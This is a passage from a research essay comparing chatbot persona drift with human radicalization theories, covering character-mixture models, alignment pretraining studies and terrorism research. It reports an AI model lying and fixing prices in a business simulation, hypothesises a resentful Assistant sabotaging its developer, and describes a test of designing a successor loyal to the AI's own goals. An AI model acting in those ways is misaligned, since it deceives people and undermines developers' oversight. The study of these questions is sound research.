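The theory doesn't settle whether the Assistant is the only part of a chatbot that has goals. On one extreme view, the model is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and has inscrutable goals of its own. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters, and only the characters have goals. Between these extremes, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters to pursue some goal, such as keeping users engaged, even if no single character has that goal.

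One experiment counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a *user's* message and had it write the rest. In the message, the user flips a coin to decide whether the model will work out a dice probability (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Over many variants of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave each side about 50%.

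A neutral predictor should not favour one side of a coin, but the result fits several explanations. The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may influence everything the network writes, including other people's lines. Marks and colleagues don't think the available evidence settles which explanation is right. The answer affects what drift would mean. A model that drifts to a new character gets new aims if all the aims belong to characters, but any aims the network has of its own could stay the same.

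### Continuing a story of grievance

Novels, memoirs, court reports and textbooks contain many accounts of people who suffer an injustice, brood on it, find others who share the grievance and turn to violence. A model that has learned to continue such accounts can produce each step in order. This does not show that anything has changed its mind along the way, and an example from Marks and colleagues helps to explain why.

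Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying. Similarly, a chatbot that begins a conversation as a moderate and ends it as an extremist may have switched from one character to another. That wouldn't be radicalization, because neither character's views changed.

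The model might also be writing a single character who changes during the story. Marks and colleagues mention *Breaking Bad*, a television series about a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord, and imagine a model that writes the Assistant into a similar story. The Assistant would be sincerely helpful at first and become corrupt later because of the plot, without having planned to. This is closer to radicalization than a switch of characters is, but the Assistant would still change because characters in such stories usually do.

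Marks and colleagues therefore warn that if a model represents the Assistant as mistreated, for example as forced into menial work, it may also write the Assistant as resentful, and a resentful character might sabotage its developer. The model would only need to have learned how people in stories respond to mistreatment. So far this is a prediction. The researchers have not seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment towards its developer, Anthropic, although it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

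### A weighted mixture of characters

The switch between characters can be written as a formula. Let $x$ be the context, $y$ the next piece of text, and $c$ a character that the model can play. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\;p(y\mid c,x)$$

The term $p(y\mid c,x)$ is the probability that character $c$ would write $y$ in context $x$, and $p(c\mid x)$ is the weight the model gives that character in that context. The weights add up to 1. A weight of 20% means about one reply in five would come from that character if an experimenter reran the conversation many times.

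Each turn of the conversation changes the weights. With only two characters, the Assistant $A$ and a radical $R$, the odds after $n$ turns are the starting odds multiplied by one factor per turn:

$$\frac{p(R\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{p(R)}{p(A)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i\mid R)}{p(x_i\mid A)}$$

Suppose post-training has made the odds 1,000 to 1 in favour of the Assistant, and every turn is four times as likely in a conversation with the radical as in one with the Assistant.

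| Turns | Odds, radical to Assistant | Probability of the radical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 : 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 : 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 : 1,000 | 6% |
| 4 | 256 : 1,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,024 : 1,000 | 51% |
| 6 | 4,096 : 1,000 | 80% |
| 7 | 16,384 : 1,000 | 94% |

The push is the same at every turn, but almost all the visible change comes between turns three and six. Nothing special happened at turn five, though someone reading the transcript might look for a cause there. Stronger post-training would delay the change without making it more gradual. Starting odds of a million to one would move the halfway point only from turn five to turn ten.

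This illustration uses invented numbers and treats the turns as independent evidence. Real turns overlap, so a tenth complaint about the same subject gives less evidence about who is speaking than the first.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how such evidence adds up. They gave Llama 3.1 8B between 0 and 128 sample exchanges. In each, the user asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the reply was the one that a certain persona would give. The personas included a psychopath and a narcissist. Then they asked a new question and recorded the probability of the answer that matched the persona. The results followed a formula with diminishing returns:

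$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the starting log odds of the persona, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the returns from extra examples diminish. The formula's predictions for settings left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Adding the persona's direction to the activations had the same effect as raising $b$, so the persona became more likely than not after fewer examples.

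Diminishing returns make the shift in the worked example much slower. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the first turn has the same effect as before, the radical reaches 6% after 9 turns, 20% after 16, 51% after 25 and 80% after 36. The rise from 6% to 80% now takes 27 turns instead of three. But the larger Llama 3.1 70B began to match the persona after only a few examples, so the change may come early in more capable models.

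These experiments used yes-or-no questions, and every example pointed the same way, which rarely happens in a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) makes a broader comparison of a model's stated beliefs and actions before and after it reads or discusses a lot of material. It is also unclear what the formula describes inside the model. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar curve to models that learn a hidden structure from context, and examines whether they accumulate evidence about the structure or copy recent text.

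The simple formula fits drift in ordinary conversation less well. If each message added a fixed amount of evidence, the message should predict the model's movement along the Assistant Axis better than it predicts the model's position there. Lu and colleagues found the reverse. The mixture could still be right if recent text counts for far more than older text, but then a slow build-up of evidence would explain only a small part of persona drift.

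### Changing what the training text says about AI

If a model's characters come from its training text, changing the text should change the characters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, along with stories about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

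The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions with two possible actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. Only some of the questions matched situations in the synthetic documents. The figures show how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

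| Training text | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects how a model plays an AI. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and it carried over to situations the examples didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. Random guessing would produce the bad action half the time, so 51% reflects the loss of a slight tendency towards the good action more than a tendency towards the bad one. The bad examples had no effect on the other questions.

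Giving all four models the same post-training narrowed the differences between them but didn't remove them. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, and the one trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time. The model with extra stories of bad AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, so adding such stories doesn't always make a worse assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

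In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote the desired character into the training text by adding short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents. In these comments, the future assistant judges what it has just read by a written set of values. Models that saw the comments from the start of training ranked truthfulness and justice highest in later moral dilemmas. Models that saw them only near the end, or never, ranked learning and creativity highest. The benefits also depended on post-training that matched the character. They shrank when the post-training answers came from elsewhere, as one would expect if post-training has to select a character before that character can affect behavior.

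The two studies differ on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added only in the last tenth of training, whereas Minder and colleagues found that late comments helped against attack prompts but did little for values. The studies used different documents and tests, and both used models far smaller than the leading ones.

Later training can also override what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 110 billion weights on documents about dispatchers who assign ships' crews by a fair-minded charter. They then trained the models on 8,192 sample decisions in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the sample decisions with ones that favoured saving money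 cut this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before. A model can therefore keep expressing the values of a character from its training text after its decisions have stopped following them.

### When an imitation guides action

All this supports the claim that models take their characters from text, but the result may be more than imitation. To play the Assistant well, a model has to keep track of what the Assistant believes and wants, and these representations affect what it writes. When the model is connected to email or a company's files, its output includes commands. In one simulation where it had to run a business for profit, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. If a model sabotages its developer because it is writing a resentful character, the damage is real, and a representation of resentment may well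 have caused it. In that case the imitation would itself be a mechanism, though not necessarily one that corresponds to the human mechanism.

Another objection is that the theory can explain almost anything. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues argued that they could have explained the results equally well if emergent misalignment had never appeared. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could just as easily have predicted a careless but kind assistant. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples look malicious, and that a failure of the bird-name experiment would have been harder to explain away. The commenter granted that the bird-name experiment was a harder case but still asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

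The objection is especially strong for drift, because one can imagine a character who would produce any given output, including one who behaves perfectly at first and later turns bad, as in *Breaking Bad*. The mixture formula avoids this problem only when researchers choose the characters beforehand and test its predictions on cases they didn't use to fit it, as Bigelow and colleagues did in their narrow setting.

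The theory may also leave out part of what newer models do. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) points out that a model which reasons before answering has to propose solutions, reject some and compare the rest, and that this search doesn't belong to any character. A character can still affect which solutions come up and which one the model chooses. For example, a friendly robot fetching coffee wouldn't consider kicking a baby out of its way. But the more training rewards finding solutions that work, the less the search may resemble anything in human text. A model could then choose an extreme action because it scored best, with no grievance or story, and neither imitation nor radicalization would describe this correctly. Marks and colleagues accept that much heavier post-training could make their theory less accurate, although they hadn't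 noticed this happening during 2025.

### Telling imitation from mechanism

The most direct test would be to train one model without stories of grievance and revenge, and another without an equal amount of other dramatic writing. If the second model became hostile after repeated insults and the first did not, the stories would be the likely source of the hostility. The filtering would be difficult, because Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data just to remove discussion of AI and sinister machines, and grievance is far more widespread. The test also couldn't determine whether the model was only imitating resentful characters or had learned a state that works like resentment, since removing the stories would remove both.

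Adding text would be easier. Researchers could write many stories in which humiliated people respond in an unusual way, such as becoming extravagantly generous. If a model trained on them grew generous when users insulted it, that would be strong evidence of imitation. The stories should show the behaviour, not just describe it. For rules missing from the later training, Baines and colleagues found that their documents had less effect when general descriptions replaced the worked examples.

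Another approach is to look for patterns that differ between stories and real life. Writers choose dramatic cases, so humiliated loners turn violent far more often in fiction than in life. An experimenter could give a model a thousand varied accounts of aggrieved people and count how often they turn violent in its continuations. A rate far above the real one would suggest that the model had learned from stories. A realistic rate would be harder to interpret, because the training text also includes research on terrorism that reports how rare violence is.

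Such tests should include models that have not had post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models predicted people's answers in a large collection of psychology experiments consistently less well than the same models did before post-training. So if an Assistant doesn't follow the human pattern, the model may have learned that pattern in pretraining and lost it in post-training.

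## The staircase model and whether drift has stages

Many of the stories that language models learn from run from grievance to blame to violence. In "The Staircase to Terrorism" (2005), Fathali Moghaddam argues that people radicalize in that order because each step makes the next one possible. He wanted to explain why so few people become terrorists when so many live with inequality or without a say in how their country is run. He describes radicalization as a staircase that narrows as it rises. Most people stay at the bottom, others leave on the way up, and those who keep climbing see fewer alternatives to violence.

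### From the ground floor to the act

Everyone starts on the ground floor, where people judge whether their living conditions are fair. Their judgment depends on whom they compare themselves with, so people who are not poor can still feel deprived. Psychologists call this relative deprivation. King and Taylor (2011), in *The Radicalization of Homegrown Jihadists*, cite a survey of American troops in the Second World War. Air force personnel complained more about promotions than the military police did, although the air force promoted far more people. Those who missed out kept seeing others move up. King and Taylor add that relative deprivation leads to collective action mainly when people feel it on behalf of their group, and when they react emotionally to the difference instead of just noticing it. People who perceive an injustice go up to the first floor.

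There they look for remedies. Some find a legitimate way to get ahead, or come to believe that those in power make decisions fairly and will listen to them. These people leave the staircase for a peaceful route, and the rest keep climbing.

On the second floor, frustration turns into anger at a target. The target may be a government that really is responsible, or a third party such as an ethnic group or a foreign country. Psychologists call the second case displaced aggression. People who become convinced that they have an enemy, and who are ready to attack it, reach the third floor.

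A violent organization can now offer them a morality in which attacking that enemy is right, or even a duty. Moghaddam calls this moral engagement. The organization also offers company and a new identity as members of a select group that will bring justice to the world, and those who find this appealing join.

On the fourth floor, recruits are inside the organization. They take on a role such as fund-raiser or bomb-maker, keep strict secrecy and lose touch with family and friends. They learn to divide the world into us and them, good and evil. In Moghaddam's account, people who come this far rarely leave alive, and they move up to the fifth floor if an opportunity for an attack arises.

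Attackers have to overcome the inhibitions people normally have about killing. This is easier if they count civilians as part of the enemy, exaggerate how different the enemy is from themselves, and are under pressure to conform and obey.

Reviewers disagree about which floor some of these processes belong on. King and Taylor put the weakening of inhibitions on the third floor, while McCauley and Moskalenko put the dehumanizing of civilians on the fifth. Lygre's Norwegian thesis about the staircase, *Terrorisme* (2009), discusses inhibitions on both floors. This makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can't use a process that can happen on two floors to tell which one a person has reached.

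### A metaphor, and two other sequences

Moghaddam presents the staircase as a metaphor and a general framework for organizing what psychologists know, not as a formal model for testing. As Lygre notes, he also means it to explain only terrorism, which he defines as politically motivated violence intended to make a population feel afraid and helpless, and so to influence decisions and change behaviour. A chatbot that drifts into encouraging a distressed user's thoughts of suicide does not fit this definition. Applying the staircase to persona drift therefore takes it beyond its intended scope. Its form, a series of states in which each makes the next possible, is the main thing that can carry over.

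Two other well-known accounts have stages. Quintan Wiktorowicz based one on a study of al-Muhajiroun, an Islamist group in Britain. As McCauley and Moskalenko summarize it, a crisis or grievance first makes someone open to new ideas. The person then gets to know activists, accepts the group's leader as the one legitimate authority on Islam, and finally accepts his claim that salvation depends on supporting jihad.

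*Radicalization in the West*, a 2007 report by the New York police analysts Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, describes four stages of radicalization, drawing on a study of about ten plots and groups. The stages are ordinary life before radicalization, a turn to a strict form of Islam (often after a crisis), full acceptance of an ideology that justifies violence, and commitment to act. The report calls the model sequential but adds that people don't always follow a perfectly straight line and that many stop partway.

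The three accounts differ on when other people become important, so at most one of them can be right if everyone follows the same fixed order. In the staircase model, a person comes to justify violence and then joins a group. Wiktorowicz puts relationships with activists before radical beliefs, and thinks a conversation with a member may set off the initial crisis. In Silber and Bhatt's model, like-minded people find each other in the second stage, before they accept violence.

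### Whether people climb in order

Lygre searched the psychological literature for evidence on each floor and on each transition between floors. He found support for most of the processes as general psychology, but little evidence linking them to terrorism and no empirical support for the transitions. Lygre, Eid and colleagues (2011) reached much the same conclusion in *Terrorism as a process* and suggested that some floors could be removed. The lack of evidence for the transitions matters because without them the staircase is only a list of influences.

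Marc Sageman's cases challenge the staircase model more directly. He studied 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that ties of family and friendship were key to how they became involved. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, he gives examples of people who developed a radical ideology only after joining a militant group through relatives or friends, and so reached the fourth floor before the third. These examples show that belief doesn't have to come first, though they don't show how common the reverse order is.

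In *The Radicalization Puzzle*, Hafez and Mullins (2015) reject the idea that radicalization is an orderly process and compare it to a jigsaw puzzle with four kinds of piece: grievances, personal networks, ideologies, and supportive environments such as prisons, websites or training camps. The pieces can form a different picture in each case. They still allow for some order, accepting that people rarely go straight from inaction to violent extremism without some ideology and a series of commitments to the cause.

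The best evidence for a sequence comes from a test of Silber and Bhatt's stages. In *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories*, Klausen (2016) compiled dated biographies of 135 offenders from court records, news reports and online posts. She listed 24 behaviours, linked nearly all of them to one of four stages, and recorded when each first appeared in a person's life. A program then checked the order using a counter for each person, which started at one and went up when the next behaviour belonged to the next stage. When a behaviour was out of order, the counter did not change and the program flagged the behaviour.

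Most offenders followed a fairly predictable order, although no behaviour appeared in every biography. Of the 93 who immersed themselves in a group of fellow extremists, 97% did so at the expected point. Lifestyle changes, such as growing a beard, came at the expected point in about 80% of cases. Dropping out of school, which many people regard as an early sign, came at the expected point in only 49%.

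Some of this order comes from the method. The last stage includes buying materials for an attack and travelling to join a foreign group, and every timeline ends with an arrest, a death or such a journey. These behaviours almost have to come last, and they fitted the model in 100% of cases. Klausen also studied only offenders, so her results can't show how many people take the early steps and go no further.

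The scores also seem to depend on how the cases were coded. An earlier paper, *Toward a Behavioral Model of "Homegrown" Radicalization Trajectories* (Klausen, Campion and colleagues, 2015), covered the first 68 cases and found that immersion among extremists came at the expected stage only about 60% of the time, and earlier in the rest. If those 68 cases are among the final 135, the new cases can't explain the rise to 97%, because the final count has only three people out of sequence, fewer than the first 68 cases had.

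The stages fit one of the biographies only loosely. Najibullah Zazi, who later planned to bomb the New York subway, became immersed in a group before he changed his lifestyle, which reverses the model's order. By November 2006 he was spending much of his time with two friends, often listening to online lectures and discussing their duties as Muslims. He grew out his beard and changed how he dressed around January 2008.

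One reply to these criticisms is that a framework can organize findings without fixing an order. This matches Moghaddam's own description of the staircase, and it is reasonable given Lygre's finding that most of the processes have support. But it reduces the staircase to a list of influences, much like the puzzle that Hafez and Mullins propose. McCauley and Moskalenko read the staircase more strictly, as a fixed sequence in which no floor can be skipped. Only this strict reading predicts stages that researchers could test for in a language model.

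### Order and skipping in language models

On a strict reading of the staircase model, a language model that drifts towards harm should pass through every stage in a fixed order. The same message should affect it differently depending on what came earlier in the conversation. It should also treat fewer options as available at each stage.

In the staircase model, people change as they climb. A conversation changes only the text in a language model's context, so path dependence in a model can only mean that the content or order of earlier text affects its later responses.

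If drift followed a fixed sequence, order should matter, but in *ContextEcho* shuffled coding sessions had about the same effect as unshuffled ones. This is a weak test of the staircase, because only the language model's manner changed, and debugging a program doesn't involve a grievance or an enemy.

The harmful conversations that Lu and colleagues describe don't seem to follow Moghaddam's floors either. They were about a user's distress or the model's consciousness, not an injustice or a search for someone to blame.

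It is easier to make a model skip stages. In one test, Lu and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to play an eco-extremist who promotes violence, and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Its first reply included suggestions for vandalism and cyberattacks, along with the statement that if destroying a facility could prevent harm to the environment, "then so be it".

The example shows that a model can talk like someone on an upper floor without any text that takes it through the lower ones. A defender of stages could answer that the word "eco-extremist" already implies a grievance and an enemy, so the model began with a character who had already climbed most of the staircase. Either way, the example doesn't show that drift skips stages, because a model that plays a part on request isn't drifting.

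The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether it happened in stages. Evidence for a different character can build up steadily and still produce a sudden change (see the previous section). In an attempt to radicalize models (described in a later section), the change came early and then levelled off.

### What the latest message explains

Lu and colleagues' data also bear on whether the path a model takes affects where it ends up. For each model, they turned 15,000 user messages from the simulated conversations into embeddings and used these to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis. The embeddings explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends most strongly on the latest message and not on where the model was before.

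This seems to count against stages, since a person on the fourth floor should react to a remark differently from a person on the ground floor. But as Lu and colleagues point out, the user's messages also depend on the conversation. A user who has just received a strange, poetic reply may write something stranger next. That message then carries information about the earlier turns, so the calculation counts any effect of the history as an effect of the message.

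Part of the 53–77% probably also reflects the topic of conversation. The messages came from four kinds of conversation, the models' positions differed a lot between them, and embeddings easily separate a question about code from a confession of loneliness. But the topic stays much the same throughout a conversation, so it can't explain a change from one reply to the next.

The low figure for movement is also hard to interpret. Suppose that a model has no memory at all, so that its position $p_t$ depends only on the latest message $u_t$ and some unrelated noise $e_t$:

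$$p_t = f(u_t) + e_t$$

Its movement since the previous reply is then

$$p_t - p_{t-1} = f(u_t) - f(u_{t-1}) + e_t - e_{t-1}$$

The latest message determines only the first term on the right. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in position that the latest message explains, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the effects of one message and the next. Under simple assumptions, the share of the variation in *movement* that the latest message explains is

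$$\frac{R^2(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-\rho R^2)}$$

If $R^2$ is 0.65, the middle of the range that Lu and colleagues found, and messages are uncorrelated, the latest message would explain about a third of the movement. If consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55, it would explain 10%. The 0.55 is an assumption, but consecutive messages usually resemble each other. So a model with no memory could produce both published figures.

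A model with substantial memory could also produce the published figures. Suppose each reply moves the model only part of the way from its previous position to the one the new message prompts. If the user keeps sending similar messages, the model will soon reach that position and stay there. Its position will then closely match the latest message, and its remaining movements will be mostly noise. The figures are evidence against a simple running total, in which every message adds its own shift to the previous position, but they can't show whether the path matters in other ways.

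Another of Lu and colleagues' results looks more like path dependence. When they assigned a model a role, its position during the first reply predicted how often it would answer a harmful request in the second. However, the role instruction was still in the context during the second reply, so it may have caused both the position and the harmful answer.

Models can recover from drift quickly. A few ordinary questions about investing returned Qwen to the Assistant's range, whereas recruits in Moghaddam's staircase model rarely come back down from the fourth floor.

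### Whether the options narrow

The eco-extremist example is also relevant to the prediction that options narrow. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama towards the Assistant and asked the same question, it suggested organizing boycotts and reporting the businesses to regulators. These are first-floor remedies, so a model's position on the axis can affect the kind of remedy it proposes. But the example doesn't show that the number of options shrinks as a conversation goes on.

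To measure that, researchers could copy a conversation at several points, ask each copy a few hundred times what to do next, and sort the answers into kinds. If $p_i$ is the share of answers of kind $i$, the effective number of options is

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If four kinds of answer come up equally often, $N = 4$. If one makes up 85% of the answers and the other three make up 5% each, $N$ falls to 1.8.

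Evidence for the staircase model would have to show that a language model's peaceful options disappeared while harmful ones remained, and that this happened before the harmful act. A drop in the number of options wouldn't be enough. A good assistant also narrows its suggestions as it learns more about a problem, and a language model talking to a copy of itself tends to settle into a characteristic pattern without any grievance.

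Moghaddam's claim is also about which options people see. A model might stop suggesting a complaint to the authorities but still list it when asked what peaceful steps are available. The model would then still recognize the option even though it had stopped choosing it.

### An experiment that could detect stages

A proper test needs user messages that don't depend on the model's replies. Suppose a model is helping a tenants' group in a dispute with a landlord and can open a file with the landlord's home address. The harmful act would be publishing that address in the group's newsletter.

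1. Before the experiment, the researchers write a block of user messages for each floor below the act. One describes unfair rent rises, another reports that the council ignores complaints, another blames the landlord's family, and so on. The wording stays the same whatever the model answers.
2. They run the blocks in the staircase order, in other orders, and with one block at a time replaced by neutral messages of the same length. Every version ends with the same request, to write tonight's newsletter.
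3. After each block they ask a copy of the conversation one question per floor, such as whether the rent is fair and who is to blame. They score the order in which the answers change with a counter like Klausen's. Scoring the same answers in random order shows how much apparent sequence would arise by chance.
4. They count how often the newsletter includes the address.

Two of the blocks are enough to show what to look for. One blames the landlord's family, and the other argues that tenants have a duty to frighten them. The invented figures below show how likely the model is to publish the address under three accounts of how it works.

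| Blocks in the conversation | Evidence adds up | Only the latest block counts | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Blame only | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Duty only | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Blame, then duty | 18% | 10% | 20% |
| Duty, then blame | 18% | 2% | 1% |

The most informative result is the one for the duty messages alone. If the model has to pass through blame first, an argument that works well after the blame messages should have almost no effect without them. An order effect alone wouldn't prove that there are stages, because a model that reacts only to recent text also behaves differently when the blocks are reordered. A before-and-after comparison, like the one in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, can measure how far a model's beliefs move, but finding out whether one change depends on another requires versions with missing and reordered blocks.

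If the results fit the stages column, researchers could suppress the model's representation of blame, as in the test proposed for the insulted chatbot. If the duty messages then lost their effect, this would be good evidence that blame is a causal step inside the model.

A model could still show stages of this kind by imitating its training data, since many stories put anger before violence. To test this, researchers could train one copy of the model on stories in which people come to believe in violence and then join a group, and another on stories like Sageman's cases, in which people join their friends and adopt the beliefs later. If each copy then changed in the order its own stories used, the stages would be learned imitation.

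## Significance-quest theory and whether models have anything like the need it requires

Arie Kruglanski's significance-quest theory allows people to change in different orders. *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues, 2014) allows that one person may lose standing and then find an ideology, while another joins a group of friends and picks up their beliefs later. But the theory requires a motive. People want to matter and be respected, and a few come to want this so much that they will kill or die for it. A language model could produce any sequence of replies without such a motive, so this theory is harder for it to satisfy than the staircase model.

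### From a slight to an attack

First, something has to arouse the need for significance. Kruglanski and colleagues describe three triggers that can do this. The first is a loss of significance, through personal failure or other people's contempt for one's group. Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother in 2013, had dropped out of college and was out of work, and his successful uncles called his side of the family losers. The second is the threat of such a loss. Letters by Japanese kamikaze pilots show that they did not want to die, but refusing would have brought unbearable shame on them and their families. The third is a chance to gain significance, as when Hamas summer camps teach children that martyrdom will bring them glory.

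The need then crowds out other concerns. Most people who want respect also want to stay alive, look after their families and avoid killing anyone, and these wishes hold them back. Kruglanski and colleagues measure radicalization by how far the need outweighs these other wishes. Someone who approves of terrorism but carries on with ordinary life is less radicalized than a cook in a terrorist organization, who is less radicalized than a fighter. A member of the suicide squad of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, told interviewers that in the group "family and relationships are forgotten".

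Someone with this need depends on a narrative for the means of satisfying it. A narrative that justifies terrorism has three parts: a grievance, a culprit, and violence as a moral and effective way to remove the dishonour. A network of friends or relatives passes on the narrative, vouches for it and honours those who act on it. Need, narrative and network give the theory's later form its name, the 3N model. *Socioideology* proposes a variant that merges narrative and network into one factor and gives the need the dominant role.

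The same need can lead to kindness when the narrative is different. Kruglanski and colleagues treat reminders of death as a threat to significance, and they cite an experiment with Shiite Muslims in Iran in which such reminders generally made attitudes to the West more aggressive. When participants also read compassionate verses from the Koran, the reminders reduced hostility to the United States instead.

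The need for significance should also weaken once it is satisfied. A former member of ETA, the Basque separatist group, still believed in the armed struggle but felt he had done his "fair share" and could return to his own life.

No step in this sequence is obviously limited to humans. According to *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, one need can suppress others in many species, though usually only for a short time. In people, the narrative and the network can sustain this imbalance for years.

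### The evidence in people

*Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2016) compared violent and nonviolent offenders in a sample of 1,496 far-left, far-right and Islamist extremists who had radicalized in the United States. Of these, 62% had been violent. Most of the others had committed offences such as money laundering or tax fraud for their cause.

Economic failure and troubled relationships were both associated with violence. The researchers measured economic failure with an index that combined unemployment, work history and social class. People at the top of the index had 4.32 times the odds of violence of people at the bottom. If people at the bottom had a 50% chance of being violent, people at the top would have an 81% chance. People with trouble in both romantic and other relationships had 2.45 times the odds of people with trouble in neither.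 After the researchers adjusted for radical contacts, age, education, criminal record and other factors, the ratio for economic failure fell to 2.81 and the ratio for relationships rose to 3.45.

Much of the data was missing, however. The researchers didn't know the employment status of 57% of the offenders or the romantic history of 76%, so they estimated the missing values statistically. They left six of their eleven indicators of lost significance out of the main analysis because more than 80% of the values were missing. Two of the six, a fall in social standing and expulsion from a group, are probably the closest to humiliation. Each was known for only about 200 people, and neither had a significant link to violence. Unemployment may make people feel that they don't matter, but it also leaves them with more time and less to lose.

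The results for social networks were also mixed. Compared with offenders who had violent radical friends, those whose radical friends had stayed within the law or committed only nonviolent crimes had less than half the odds of being violent. But offenders with no radical friends were about as likely to be violent as those with violent radical friends, and family members' views made no significant difference.

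Bélanger, Moyano and colleagues (2019), in *Radicalization Leading to Violence*, tested all three Ns together. In a survey of 470 Canadians, those who felt more alienated from society expressed more support for political violence, and those who supported violence were more willing to join a radical group. The researchers found the same pattern in Pakistan and Spain. However, their measure of alienation included statements such as "I refuse to be part of Canadian society". A person who agrees may have rejected society without having been humiliated by it. In a fourth study, the researchers made Americans feel alienated, which increased their support for violence partly by making it seem morally justified.

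Reviews of the literature find more support for the desire for significance than for the effect of losing it. Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *Significance Quest*, combined 42 studies and found that violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance, moderately with narrative and network, and weakly with the need that is supposed to set off the quest. The results depended on how researchers measured or manipulated each element. Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues (2024), in *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, reviewed 84 studies and counted 74 findings that supported the theory's predictions and 29 that went against them. The link between lost significance and extremism was among the least consistent.

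Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, looked more broadly at needs for belonging, self-esteem, respect and meaning. They gathered 248 correlations from 75 samples totaling 30,082 participants.

| Needs and extremism | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| How far a need is satisfied | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| How much a person desires it | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.28 |
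| Reputation and respect only | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Islamist extremism only | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Far-left extremism only | −0.21 | −0.28 to −0.14 |

The overall association disappears because two opposite ones cancel out. People whose needs are satisfied are slightly less extreme, with a correlation of −0.09 that accounts for less than 1% of the variation in extremism. People who strongly desire to satisfy those needs are more extreme, with a correlation of 0.21 that accounts for about 4%. The association reverses for far-left extremism, but this is hard to interpret because the last three rows mix measures of satisfaction with measures of desire. Only two of the 248 correlations concerned actual behaviour, and the rest were mainly about attitudes and intentions.

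Experiments give better evidence about causes, at least for effects much milder than violence. Kruglanski and colleagues describe one in which participants played a rigged video game that supposedly predicted their intelligence and success in life. Those who failed were more likely to choose to do the next task in a group. ISSEP's *Living on the Edge* reports that an induced loss of significance increased people's desire for definite answers, which was associated with more extreme political views.

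The best-known evidence that restoring significance helps comes from Sri Lanka, where the government detained former Tamil Tigers after their defeat in 2009. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* describes a study, led by the psychologist David Webber, that compared 490 detainees in a full rehabilitation programme with 111 in a minimal version. The full programme included classes, counselling and successful Tamil mentors. Over a year, support for violent extremism fell more among detainees in the full programme, and the researchers attribute this to the other ways it gave them to feel significant. In a second study, 179 former fighters held less extreme views than 144 Tamils who had never fought.

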